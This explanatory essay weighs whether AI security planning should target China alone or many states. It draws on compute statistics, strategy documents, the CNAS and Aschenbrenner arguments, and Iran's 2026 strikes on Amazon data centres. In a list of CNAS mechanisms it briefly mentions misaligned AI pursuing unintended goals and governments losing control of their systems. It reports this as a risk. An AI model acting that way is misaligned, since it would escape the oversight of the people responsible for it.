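# One rival or many: choosing the adversary in national security planning for AI competition

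## What is an adversary model, and which two are in dispute?

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic power, and a few of them compete to develop the most capable systems. The United States currently leads, and China is second. A leading state has to decide whom its security policy should guard against, because its export rules, alliances, laboratory security and the terms of any agreement depend on the answer. China is the only adversary in most American strategies. Critics argue that many other countries, including friendly ones, can harm the leader enough that its policy should account for them too.

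The debate uses a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) have in mind systems that plan, reason and coordinate across complex work, as opposed to narrow tools such as image recognition. A model's weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100 chip from the American firm Nvidia. An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or access may go to foreigners. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026)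 recounts how the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022.

### The parts of an adversary model

An adversary model is a planner's working assumption about who may act against the state, with what means, for what reasons and within what limits. The idea is most explicit in computer security. *Security Concepts and Principles*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security and the Internet*, argues that such a model is needed because the defences that stop one man with a gun will not stop a battalion of tanks. The chapter lists what an analyst should specify about the attacker: objectives, methods, capabilities, funding, and whether the attacker starts inside or outside the system.

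For states, the list reduces to identity, capability, motive and constraints. Constraints matter more between governments than between a hacker and a company. A government with the means and a motive may still hold back because it fears retaliation, sells to the target's market or relies on the target's army.

Changing the adversary's identity is enough to change the policy. Suppose an American company wants to run a frontier model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Washington must set the export licence conditions. If the adversary is China, the dangers are theft of the weights and covert rental of the chips to Chinese firms, so the licence should require customer checks, regular chip counts and a guarded network. If the adversary is Iran, the danger is a missile strike, which calls for air defence and spare capacity in another country, since customer checks would not help.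 A planner worried about the Emirati government itself, after some future quarrel with Washington, would cap the share of American compute abroad and keep a way to switch the model off from the United States. Money spent on one of these precautions buys very little of the others.

### Named threats and ranges of capability

A planner can start with a named opponent and work out what it could do, or start with a harmful act and ask who could carry it out. The textbook chapter includes both approaches. One scheme sorts attackers into named groups, such as foreign intelligence services and organised crime, and another ranks them from Level 1 to Level 4 by capability and intent, regardless of who they are. Defence planners call it threat-based planning when they start with a named opponent, and capabilities-based planning when they start with what an opponent might do.

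Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld put the capabilities-based approach at the centre of American policy in the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001). In his foreword, he asks planners to focus more on "how an adversary might fight" than on who the adversary is or where the war will be. The report's strategy chapter justifies this on the grounds that nobody could know which nation, "combination of nations, or non-state actor" would threaten the country decades later.

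*Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 monograph by Davis for the research organisation RAND, gives the fullest account of the method. Planners first list plausible conflicts, some of them without a named enemy. They then pick out the most important missions in those conflicts, such as halting an invasion quickly or destroying mobile missile launchers. They devise several ways of doing each mission and test them under bad conditions, such as short warning or an enemy who blocks access to bases. Finally, they choose among the options within a limited budget.

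Under the older method, planners wrote one or two detailed scenarios, each with a particular enemy, a warning time and an order of battle, and then required forces that could win them. Davis calls the enemy in such a scenario a bounding threat. Planners hoped that forces fit to meet it would also cope with whatever else came up. Davis calls this "a trick", but says it worked reasonably well because the Soviet Union challenged the United States worldwide, on land and at sea, in the air and in space. Preparing for that one opponent therefore meant preparing for nearly every kind of fight.

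As Davis argues, capabilities-based planning still considers threats. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also faults the older, threat-based approach more for relying on single scenarios than for using threats. *Bad Idea*, a 2017 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, treats the argument over the two labels as largely a false one and reduces the difference to the range of threats that planners examine.

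Colonel Michael Pietrucha was more critical, arguing in USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) that the 2001 review gave up the hard work of identifying adversaries and countermeasures in advance, and that the resulting "false clarity" narrowed strategy instead of broadening it as intended. He has a point, and Davis partly concedes it when he writes that serious planning needs specific, concrete scenarios. A planner who refuses to name an adversary cannot say what would deter it, because each government has its own motives and constraints. A usable broad approach therefore still has to name specific adversaries, but more of them than a narrow approach would.

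### The single-rival model and the broad model

In the single-rival model, planners base policy requirements on one strong competitor, usually China, and treat other countries as allies to recruit, markets to win or smuggling routes to close. In the broad model, planners also base separate requirements on many non-dominant countries (states that are neither the leader nor its main rival at the frontier). The broad model still includes China, and its defenders don't have to believe that Iran or the Netherlands is China's equal.

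The single-rival model rests on the argument that China is a bounding threat, meaning that preparing for China also covers the smaller dangers. This is plausible for some dangers, since a laboratory that can keep its weights from Chinese intelligence can probably keep them from North Korean intelligence too. But the argument fails when a friendly country declines to ship a chip-making machine, because protection against Chinese spies does not replace the machine. Planners therefore have to check, danger by danger, whether China bounds the rest as the Soviet Union roughly did.

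The textbook chapter's arithmetic of risk puts the disagreement compactly. For a single threat, risk is the product of the threat's likelihood T, the target's vulnerability V to it and the cost C if it succeeds. Overall risk is the sum over all threats:

$$R = \sum_i T_i V_i C_i$$

Supporters of the single-rival model believe that China's terms dominate the sum, or that measures that reduce those terms also reduce the others. Supporters of the broad model believe that the other terms are large, or that policy aimed at China does not reduce them. The formula cannot settle this dispute because nobody has credible values to put in it. The same chapter warns that precise estimates are unreliable for rare attacks by intelligent opponents, whose aims and abilities change.

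Forecasts of where AI power is heading also differ. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar. He expects that followers will never catch up if progress keeps demanding enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if advanced models begin to improve themselves. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, agrees that the United States and China dominate now but sees a path to a multipolar field, in which smaller countries benefit from defence spending, worries about dependence and a possible fall in AI valuations. The two views are less opposed than they look, because Bego works with a short horizon, labels her conclusions speculative and excludes artificial general intelligence, the case in which Segal expects the gap to widen. Despite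 his forecast, Segal also wants American strategy to prepare for an uncertain distribution of AI power.

### How compute and frontier models are divided

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development, used customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries combined. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but that many are weaker models.

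Older figures sometimes put China's share higher. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put it at 15 percent in May 2025, compared with about three-quarters for the United States and marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. That count covers only large clusters of chips, not all chips, so the difference between 15 and 10 percent does not show that China's share fell.

Chinese totals are also the least certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for China as lower bounds because they could include only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Even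 the top of the smuggling range is only a little over 9 percent of that, which matters a great deal to Chinese developers but does not make China an equal. Domestic production will not close the gap soon either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

AI compute is not always located in its owner's country. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of their data centres are outside the United States. Chinese customers also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimates because no chip enters China.

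Frontier models are even more concentrated. Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models in August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Segal gives a dated count, for 2024, of forty notable models from the United States, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Other countries hold close to a fifth of recent compute but do almost none of the frontier training, which suggests that much of their capacity runs American or Chinese models.

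All of this favours the single-rival model if the danger is that somebody overtakes the leader, but it does not help identify who can interrupt the leader's supplies or damage its data centres.

### Three groups of non-dominant countries

**Hostile states with weak AI.** Iran, North Korea and Russia have a motive to harm the United States but little prospect of building a frontier model. "Weak" refers only to their AI. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and Iran did not need an advanced model for its strikes in the Gulf. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which borders Iran, would probably not derail the growth of compute but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The danger from this group depends partly on how far AI will lower the resources needed for a cyber, chemical or biological attack, which Pruet and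 colleagues list as an unresolved question.

**States that deal with both sides.** The Gulf states, India and Kazakhstan trade with Washington and Beijing and prefer not to choose between them. Segal counts the Gulf states and India among the "middle AI powers" that hope to gain an advantage in some part of the technology, such as energy or data centres, and so depend less on either capital. States in this group want independence, and the harm they can do comes mostly from what passes through them. Malaysia, which also belongs in the group, is an example. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch is indirect evidence of smuggling, which could have happened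 without any hostility toward the United States within the Malaysian government.

**Allies with leverage.** Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom are American allies, and several of them supply something that American AI cannot do without. According to the supply-chain map *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese firms supply over 90 percent of the light-sensitive coatings, and two South Korean firms make about 88 percent of the high-bandwidth memory. Britain's leverage is softer and comes more from diplomacy, intelligence and a growing defence-technology sector. Taiwan is in a similar position to these countries, though it is not a treaty ally. Its company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, but the usual fear is that China will attack Taiwan, not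 that Taiwan will refuse to supply them. *AI's Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026) argues that a country can miss out on most of AI's economic gains and still have leverage if it supplies one essential input.

A government cannot automatically use a monopoly held by one of its companies against other countries. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) mapped 137 elements of the AI supply chain across 47 countries and territories, recording separately where suppliers have their headquarters and where the work takes place. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions in the chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place there. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither the location of a headquarters nor that of the work establishes government control. In an adversary model,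 ASML's capability therefore counts as the Dutch government's only so far as Dutch law lets ministers stop a shipment.

A state can therefore be a threat without being an enemy. The textbook chapter's list of adversaries ends with employees who mean no harm and know little about security, because a careless insider can let an attacker in just as a spy can. The equivalent among states is an ally that withholds a chipmaking machine over a trade dispute or loses track of chips at its ports. The Netherlands is more able than North Korea to disrupt American chip supplies, but its motive and constraints put it far down the list of threats. The Dutch want the alliance to last and rely on it for their defence. Deterrence is of little use against a friendly supplier or a negligent customs office, but alternative suppliers, stockpiles, shared customs data and attention to the ally's grievances may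 help.

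## Why do most American strategies plan against China?

American planners concentrate on China because they think no other country could take the lead in AI, and because they fear that nobody could catch a leader who got far enough ahead. If both beliefs are right, a planner can judge any policy, including those on chip sales, laboratory security, safety rules and alliances, by whether it widens or narrows the gap with China.

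### The argument step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for planning against China in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people at most mental work, to be followed quickly by superintelligence, AI far beyond any human.

He first argued that China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing American technology, although Chinese models in 2024 were at best as good as those from second-tier American laboratories. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and a Huawei chip gave perhaps a third to a half as much performance per dollar as its Nvidia equivalent. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States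 has in total. American laboratories had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that he thought Chinese spies could easily steal those algorithms or the finished model weights.

No other country has this combination, and almost all frontier models come from the United States or China. China also has many AI researchers. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. In its *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and names no other AI competitor.

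A lead in AI could then become a lasting military advantage, which Aschenbrenner illustrates with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and well-prepared defences, but the American-led coalition had weapons and sensors that he estimates were twenty to thirty years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because billions of automated scientists would produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade. The leader might even find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers. The comparison depends entirely on this faster research, since a two-year lead at the present pace would not decide a war between great powers.

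If a few months can settle the outcome, staying ahead of China matters more than other goals. Aschenbrenner argues that even safety depends on the size of the lead, because a country could stop for six months to make sure it controlled its systems if it were two years ahead, but would not dare if it were two months ahead.

In his essays, he also considers that Iran and North Korea might steal badly guarded weights and use them to design biological weapons. But he proposes the same remedy as for China, which is to secure the laboratories and stay ahead. He is therefore treating China as a bounding threat, since planning for the other two countries adds no further requirements.

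### From the essays to government policy

Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022, AI policy specialists wanted to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general. Only later did they focus on China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first.

By 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation as a sign of how far the idea of a race had spread. In a January 2025 memo, SCSP (2025), a policy group linked to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, described the United States and China as "openly competing" for leadership in AGI. The Trump administration's *2025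 AI Action Plan*, released that July, opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

The Biden and Trump administrations both saw China as the rival but disagreed about the nature of the race. According to Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep the advantage. They therefore tried to limit China's access to advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers reject that view. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's.

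The Biden officials see every advanced chip sold to China as a loss, while Sacks thinks a sale can be a gain because it keeps Chinese developers on American hardware. Naming China as the adversary therefore decides much less than it seems to, because a planner still has to decide which gap matters.

### How the latest documents rank adversaries

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) set the direction for the documents that followed. ANSI (2025), a standards body, highlighted the White House's desire for American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", to lead the world. The strategy is strikingly mild on Russia. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, points out that the White House did not call Russia a challenge to the United States and wrote only that many Europeans see it as an existential threat.

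The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, released its *2026 National Defense Strategy* in January. The strategy has four priorities: defending the homeland and the Western Hemisphere, deterring China, sharing more of the burden with allies, and rebuilding the arms industry. The only rival state they name is China. In *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*, McBrien (2026) reports that the threat chapter covers, in order, the homeland and hemisphere, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, and "simultaneity", the danger that several opponents will act at the same time.

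The table compares that order with the intelligence agencies' view of cyber threats. Its entries on the defence strategy are based on OSW's summary and CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*.

| State | Department of War, January 2026 | U.S. Intelligence Community on cyber threats, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Second, after the homeland; the aim is to deter it "through strength, not confrontation" | Most active and persistent threat to government, company and infrastructure networks |
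| Russia | Third; a manageable threat to NATO's eastern members, and a nuclear, submarine, cyber and space threat to the United States | Persistent and advanced threat of attack and espionage |
| Iran | Fourth, because of its nuclear programme | Past success against weak defences; lasting intent to attack |
| North Korea | Fifth; mainly a threat to South Korea and Japan, with missiles that can reach the United States | Sophisticated and agile; cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime bring in at least $1 billion a year |

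According to CSIS, the defence planners do not treat a conventional war with Russia or North Korea as a major reason for the size and shape of American forces. This is close to applying the single-rival model to the budget, since the planners still count other opponents but China has the most influence on what the country buys. Their aims towards China are nevertheless limited. Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026) points to a passage in which the planners deny any wish to dominate, strangle or humiliate the country. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's talk of global dominance.

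China's rank also depends on the type of threat. In its top concerns for the American homeland, the Intelligence Community lists organised crime, drug trafficking, migration and Islamist terrorism before competition between major powers. In assessing missile threats, the agencies add Pakistan to the four main opponents and expect the number of missiles that could strike the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also name Egypt, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, several of them American partners, as regional powers that use weapons aid, proxies or their own forces to provoke rivals or tilt nearby conflicts. The four main opponents help one another selectively, which increases the threat from each, according to ThePrint's report on the assessment.

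The newest document, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, is the least tied to a named rival. It usually refers to "potential adversaries" and names China mainly when discussing research funding and investment, where the White House objects to Beijing's policy of steering private business toward military ends. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, still read the document as a warning about losing the advantage to China. That reading is fair, since few other states fit the description of a power contesting American leadership in key technologies.

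Much of the White House's planning would nonetheless suit the broad model. The White House wants to stop any adversary from doing serious harm in the United States without first facing the American military. It also wants spare capacity spread across places and technologies so that no single breakthrough defeats the whole system. It recognizes that the United States sometimes needs systems that less capable countries cannot match and sometimes needs an edge over an adversary's closest equivalent, two standards that talk of a gap conflates. Only the second standard requires a comparison with China.

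### How AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, addresses the claim that a lead would last. It assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is close or already exists, and examines how either government might gain or lose power as a result.

Its main point is that AGI does not automatically give a country power. A government has to apply the technology to particular valuable tasks, and the AI has to do them better or more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS thinks this could sometimes fail. A country might have the world's best model but lack the factories, power stations or trained officers to make much use of it.

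CNAS proposes five mechanisms by which the balance could shift:

- **Economic growth and productive capacity.** More output pays for more of everything else, including weapons and compute. A RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the case in which an early lead in AGI reinforces itself and becomes lasting dominance instead of a temporary head start.
- **Influence over the global information environment.** A country whose systems people everywhere use to find and produce information could shape what they see. CNAS wants Washington to limit the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure.
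- **New military capabilities.** This is Aschenbrenner's mechanism. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.
- **Large-scale misalignment or loss of control.** Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and a government that could not control its own systems might lose power to them.
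- **Downstream political effects.** Rapid change could divide a society at home, which is why CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the shock.

The last two could weaken the country that gets AGI first. A planner who measures success only by months of lead over China would count an American system as a victory even if no one could control it.

The report then follows the competition through four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. The second recommendation makes sense only if a follower can sometimes acquire the leader's technology. Aschenbrenner's account has the same difficulty, because he thinks a lead could be decisive but also that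 Chinese spies can steal the technology behind it almost at will. The lasting advantage he describes therefore depends on a level of laboratory security that he says did not exist.

CNAS adds that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. That would make it harder to use part of a lead for safety work, because a government that cannot measure its lead does not know how much of it to use.

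Rendall and colleagues make a broader case against racing, based on three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. Fear of a rival's decisive advantage is enough to cause a war, even if the advantage is imaginary, because a government that expects to be helpless next year may attack this year. They also object that Aschenbrenner never explains how Washington would get from a lead to a safe world. China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind and then accept American terms, and an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

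Aschenbrenner argues that seeking a lead over China is better than the alternative, a treaty between two nearly equal rivals. He expects such a treaty to collapse because either side could gain so much by breaking it, and he thinks only a country with a clear lead can be cautious. Rendall and colleagues respond that a lead results in caution only if the leading country wants to be cautious, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Their argument is stronger on this point, because how much a lead helps safety depends on what the leading country decides to do with it, which can't be determined by measuring the size of the lead.

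### What is China trying to do?

The single-rival argument assumes that China could overtake the United States, and much of its urgency comes from the belief that China is trying to. The evidence that China is racing to build AGI is thin. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. He said they want AI as a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and that the army and security agencies want it too.

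China's planning documents support his view. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also had not brought the country's compute under central control, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI programme.

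Spending follows the same pattern. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. Some of that difference is due to American chip controls and scarcer capital rather than choice, so it is better evidence of what Chinese companies can do than of what they want to do. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI.

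CNAS examines China from four angles and reaches a more cautious conclusion. It describes China's approach as a messy mix in which AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide the field as it does in Silicon Valley, and might never do so. Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because a government that had started a secret programme would publish much the same plans. The paper adds that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

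Defenders of the single-rival model reasonably reply that planners should watch what China could do, because intentions can change in a month while chip factories and power stations take years to build. Chan estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only several months or more, and describes China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips as "Manhattan Project-like". Domestic firms supplied 41 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more of that market before 2023. Chinese foundries aim to raise their output of advanced wafers fivefold within two years. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on planning for several possible AI futures, adds that even partial Chinese investment raises the odds of a close second place or an unexpected catch-up. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen once Beijing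 took AGI seriously, and never claimed that it was already racing in 2024.

This reply supports the claim that China is the competitor most worth watching, but it does not justify treating a Chinese crash programme as a present fact. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting on a race. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

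### One race or several?

In March 2026, Chan raised a different objection in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese companies build large models, but they also compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. A country can lead in one of these areas while trailing in another.

Chinese laboratories use compute efficiently by building models that switch on only some of their parts for each piece of text, and by storing the learned numbers less precisely to save memory. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning while probably using far less compute. Some of this progress came from distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a better one. American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the progress, because Chinese laboratories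 also publish real innovations that American researchers recognise.

China's lead is clearest in adoption. Most of the leading Chinese models are free to download and adapt, and they have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Developers from Japan to Africa build on them, and Airbnb uses them for customer service. China can also draw on its electric car, battery and phone industries to put AI into physical products. The robot maker Unitree said it produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

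Ranking the AGI contest above the others is a logically sound defense of planning against a single rival, but it rests on that argument's most speculative premise, that AGI will be decisive. If AGI brings anything like the advantage Aschenbrenner expects, the country that has it could soon win the other contests too, and a lead in robot taxis would matter little. Without a decisive AGI, the competition has no end point, and Washington could win the contest for the best model while losing the one for users.

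A second reply is that China is still the other main competitor, whichever race one picks. Chan himself still treats it as a rival. He supports selective export controls, and in a later explainer on the Chinese model Kimi K3 he called AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence". So he objects to how the race is measured rather than to the choice of adversary. But his objection does make other countries relevant again, because governments and companies in Japan, Africa and elsewhere decide the contest for adoption when they choose whose models to use. A planner who sees them only as markets to win will not ask what they want. CNAS partly concedes this point when it advises Washington to offer alternatives that avoid "unnecessary constraints on other countries' sovereign choices".

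### Who gains from the race story?

American AI companies have promoted the idea of a race for years, and many have profited from it. Transformer collects examples. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars of public money, saying China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on American companies would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, opponents of a California AI safety bill used a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to argue that the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

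Defence contractors and investors also had financial reasons to focus on China. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to sell exaggerated a foreign threat. They rely heavily on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-authored the research behind the Transformer article, so the two accounts are closer to one body of evidence than to two. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at RAND and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions the article credits with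 shaping Biden's China policy.

A claim can be true even if the company making it stands to profit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that democracies, not authoritarian governments, should be the first to build the most capable systems. The company would benefit if Washington agreed, but its revenue has no bearing on whether its argument about repression is correct. Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia wants looser ones, and each says its preference would help America win. Lobbying can explain why officials hear about China so often, but it cannot easily explain which policy they choose.

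The Chinese government published its own AI development plan in 2017, with 2030 as the target date, so companies did not invent China's ambitions. Transformer describes the aim as becoming "a world leader", while the Intelligence Community makes the stronger claim that China wants to displace the United States.

The companies' interest matters most for claims about what Beijing secretly intends, because people are easily persuaded of these claims and they are hard to check. Officials can test them against evidence that is hard to hide, such as chip output, new power supply and any move to pool the country's compute. CNAS recommends this kind of tracking, which would show fairly early whether China had begun the race that American companies have been describing since 2017.

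## What harm can countries without frontier AI do to the leader?

A country can damage the United States without coming close to it in AI. It can attack American data centres, withhold something that chipmakers need, or attack American targets using AI that anyone can rent or download. A nuclear-armed country might also act rashly if it feared that American AI would make its nuclear weapons useless. Iran has already attacked data centres, and several states already use AI in hacking. No country has yet cut off the American chip supply or gone to war over AI's threat to its nuclear weapons, so the case for those two dangers rests mostly on argument.

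### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In the United Arab Emirates, drones hit two sites run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents cloud computing power to banks, governments and AI companies. A strike close to a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it as well (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The attacks damaged buildings and power supplies, and firefighting added water damage.

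Accounts differ slightly on the dates. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia for the London defence institute RUSI, dates all three incidents to the morning of 1 March. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates the incident at one Emirati site to 1 March and those at the other two sites to 2 March.

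Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, but few people outside it noticed. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report from that week, contrasts these regional failures with the worldwide outages caused by earlier software faults at AWS. AWS divides its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three "availability zones". The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should spare the others, but all of a region's zones lie within 100 kilometres of each other. This design works well against accidents, which rarely hit two zones at once, but an attacker with enough drones can deliberately hit several. In Bahrain, the damage eventually exceeded what the design could withstand.

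Iran very probably meant to hit the two Emirati sites. Jarnecki and Sylvia point out that Iran was striking other Gulf targets fairly precisely at the time, and that its drones can easily hit a target as large as a data centre. After the attacks, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

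The first Bahrain incident is less clear. Jarnecki and Sylvia attribute the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Fars, another Iranian agency, said Iran had deliberately targeted the site to find out what part such centres played in enemy military operations. The Fars statement is weak evidence by itself, because a government that damages something valuable by accident has good reason to say it meant to.

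The intent behind the later attacks is less doubtful. Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology firms on 31 March, and on 2 April they said they had struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, as bne IntelliNews reported in *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The Oracle claim rests on the Guards' word, but the Amazon claim has better support. MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of damage at the Amazon site, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, though it did not name the company.

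In July, after a short ceasefire collapsed, the Guards announced that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site in retaliation for the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear power plant. AWS had not confirmed the strike as of 22 July, according to w.media. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports that the strike had no apparent effect on customers because Amazon had already moved them elsewhere.

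A second AWS zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones, and that it was still working on the other two. It promised further news on Bahrain in early 2027, which implies an outage there of at least nine months. Most customers had restored their systems in other regions from backups. AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for those who had not moved their data out of Bahrain in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

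Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest three motives for Iran's strikes, which could all have applied at once. Iran may have wanted to make the Gulf look unsafe for investors and hurt American technology companies, on which the American stock market depends. It may also have wanted to learn about, and perhaps disrupt, military computing. Finally, it may have wanted to make ordinary people feel the war's effects when their bank cards stopped working. Jarnecki and Sylvia doubt that Iran expected much military effect, because it probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings it struck. Kahn reports that the American military used AWS for some intelligence work, including running Anthropic's model Claude, but nobody has established whether the strikes interrupted any of it.

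That uncertainty does little to protect data centres. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers, and they move work between sites, so an enemy can suspect any large American data centre of serving the military. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported American forces.

### How the Emirates changed their AI campus

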